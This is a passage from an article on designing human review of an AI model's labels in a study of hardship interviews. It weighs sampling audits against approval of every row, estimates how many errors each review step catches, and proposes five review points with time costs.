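If R.K. missed 20 per cent of the planted errors but 60 per cent of the model's own, ρ would be 3. A value well above 1 means the reviewer tends to make mistakes in the same places as the machine, perhaps because both find the same passages confusing or because the reviewer has read the machine's reasons. To measure the miss rate for the model's own errors, the team would need another way to find some of them, such as having a colleague independently code a random sample.

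The article predicts that ρ will be higher when reviewers see the machine's verdict before recording their own, and says that this would be refuted if the order made no difference. It also predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action. It reports no experiment on either prediction.

The second prediction may not hold in the hardship study, because an audit of 500 random rows would find only about 20 of the 400 errors. The audit would still beat row-by-row approval if the approver caught fewer than 5 per cent of errors, as R.K. did by clicking once, or if the team used the errors from the audit to improve the prompt and correct the total.

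### Redesigning the hardship study

Reading all 1,000 "yes" rows would take about 17 hours and could expose 200 of the 400 errors. But it would leave the count too low, and the team would find the errors too late to improve the prompt. The team could instead spend about the same time reviewing the work at five decision points.

| Decision point | What the reviewer must do | Hours | Basis for the choice |
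|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | Two people separately code the same 50 difficult segments, then agree on a definition | 1.7 | Indirect evidence |
| Pilot | R.K. codes 300 random segments before seeing the model's labels, then rereads the disagreements | 5.3 | Sampling theory; mixed trials of judging first |
| Two full runs | R.K. decides the 90 rows on which the runs disagree | 1.5 | Arithmetic; no trial of accuracy |
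| Accepted labels | A colleague codes 500 random rows from the other 9,910 and 20 with known answers, then rereads the disagreements | 9.2 | Sampling theory |
| Final claims | R.K. reads the 20 segments that matter most to the report within their full interviews | 1.7 | Reasoning only |

The total is about 19 hours. The software should stop at each point until the reviewer responds, and rejecting a label should change the reported count.

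The two coders should test the codebook on segments about relatives, lodgers and other borderline cases, because 50 random segments would contain only about five cases of hardship. Their disagreements would show where the definition is unclear. The evidence for reviewing at this stage is indirect. It consists of the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans and the inconclusive trial of questions about an AI's assumptions.

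The pilot would contain about 12 of the model's errors, and R.K. would notice about ten of them if R.K. labelled four in five of those segments correctly. If half of the errors involved relatives, R.K. would see the same mistake about five times and could reword the prompt. Hiding the model's labels is useful mainly for measurement, because *DyMT-ESB* shows how far agreement can rise once annotators see a model's labels. The physicians' trial gives no reason to expect that judging first will also make R.K. more accurate.

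Suppose, pessimistically, that the new prompt still produces 400 errors. The two runs would disagree on 90 rows, and the first run would be wrong on 45 of them. R.K. could see both labels without learning which was more likely to be right, because one would always be "yes" and the other "no". The software could also show the two justifications in random order under neutral names, as QuanReview does. The unplanned comparison by Recchia and colleagues weakly supports reading arguments on both sides.

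The other 355 errors would be in the 9,910 rows on which the runs agreed, and a random sample of 500 would contain about 18. If the colleague were as accurate as R.K., they would disagree with the model on about 29 rows, and the model would be wrong on 14 of those. The check would miss about four errors because the colleague had made the same mistake. The team could reopen the disagreements as VERDICT's researchers did, with a choice to revise the label, stand by it or call it ambiguous. The team should show the colleague's original reason as well as the model's, so that the second look does not favour the model.

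Sampling theory supports this step most clearly. With the sample, the team could correct its total with a margin of error of about 165 cases. It could also estimate the difference between villages and towns to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose the false 8-point gap in the earlier example but not a false gap of 2 points. The team should leave the 300 pilot segments out of these estimates because it reworded the prompt to suit them.

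The 20 extra segments would test the colleague's attention. If ten of them clearly described hardship, someone who typed "no" throughout would get all ten wrong. A careful colleague might miss one or two, though ten cases are too few to measure anyone's accuracy precisely.

In the last review, R.K. would read the segments that the report quotes or relies on most, together with the conversation around them. This could catch a quotation that means something different in context, such as one cut off just after the speaker mentioned a sister. Nobody has tested a review like this. The DeTAILS participants left the final themes unchanged, so just showing the conclusions and asking for approval may achieve little.

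The approver column should also change. It should record who compared each row with its segment, or that nobody did, as is the case for more than 9,000 rows.

Even with perfect reviewers, this design would correct about 63 errors in the final data, compared with 200 if reviewers read all the "yes" labels. If the labels decided who received a hardship payment, R.K. should therefore also read the remaining "yes" rows, which would take about 15 more hours. About 170 people in hardship would still have a "no" label, so the team would also need an appeals process that is easy for refused applicants to use.

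If both runs had labelled row 4,217 "yes", it would have only a one-in-twenty chance of entering the random sample. The pilot offers a better chance of avoiding the mistake, because the prompt could then be reworded to exclude relatives' troubles.
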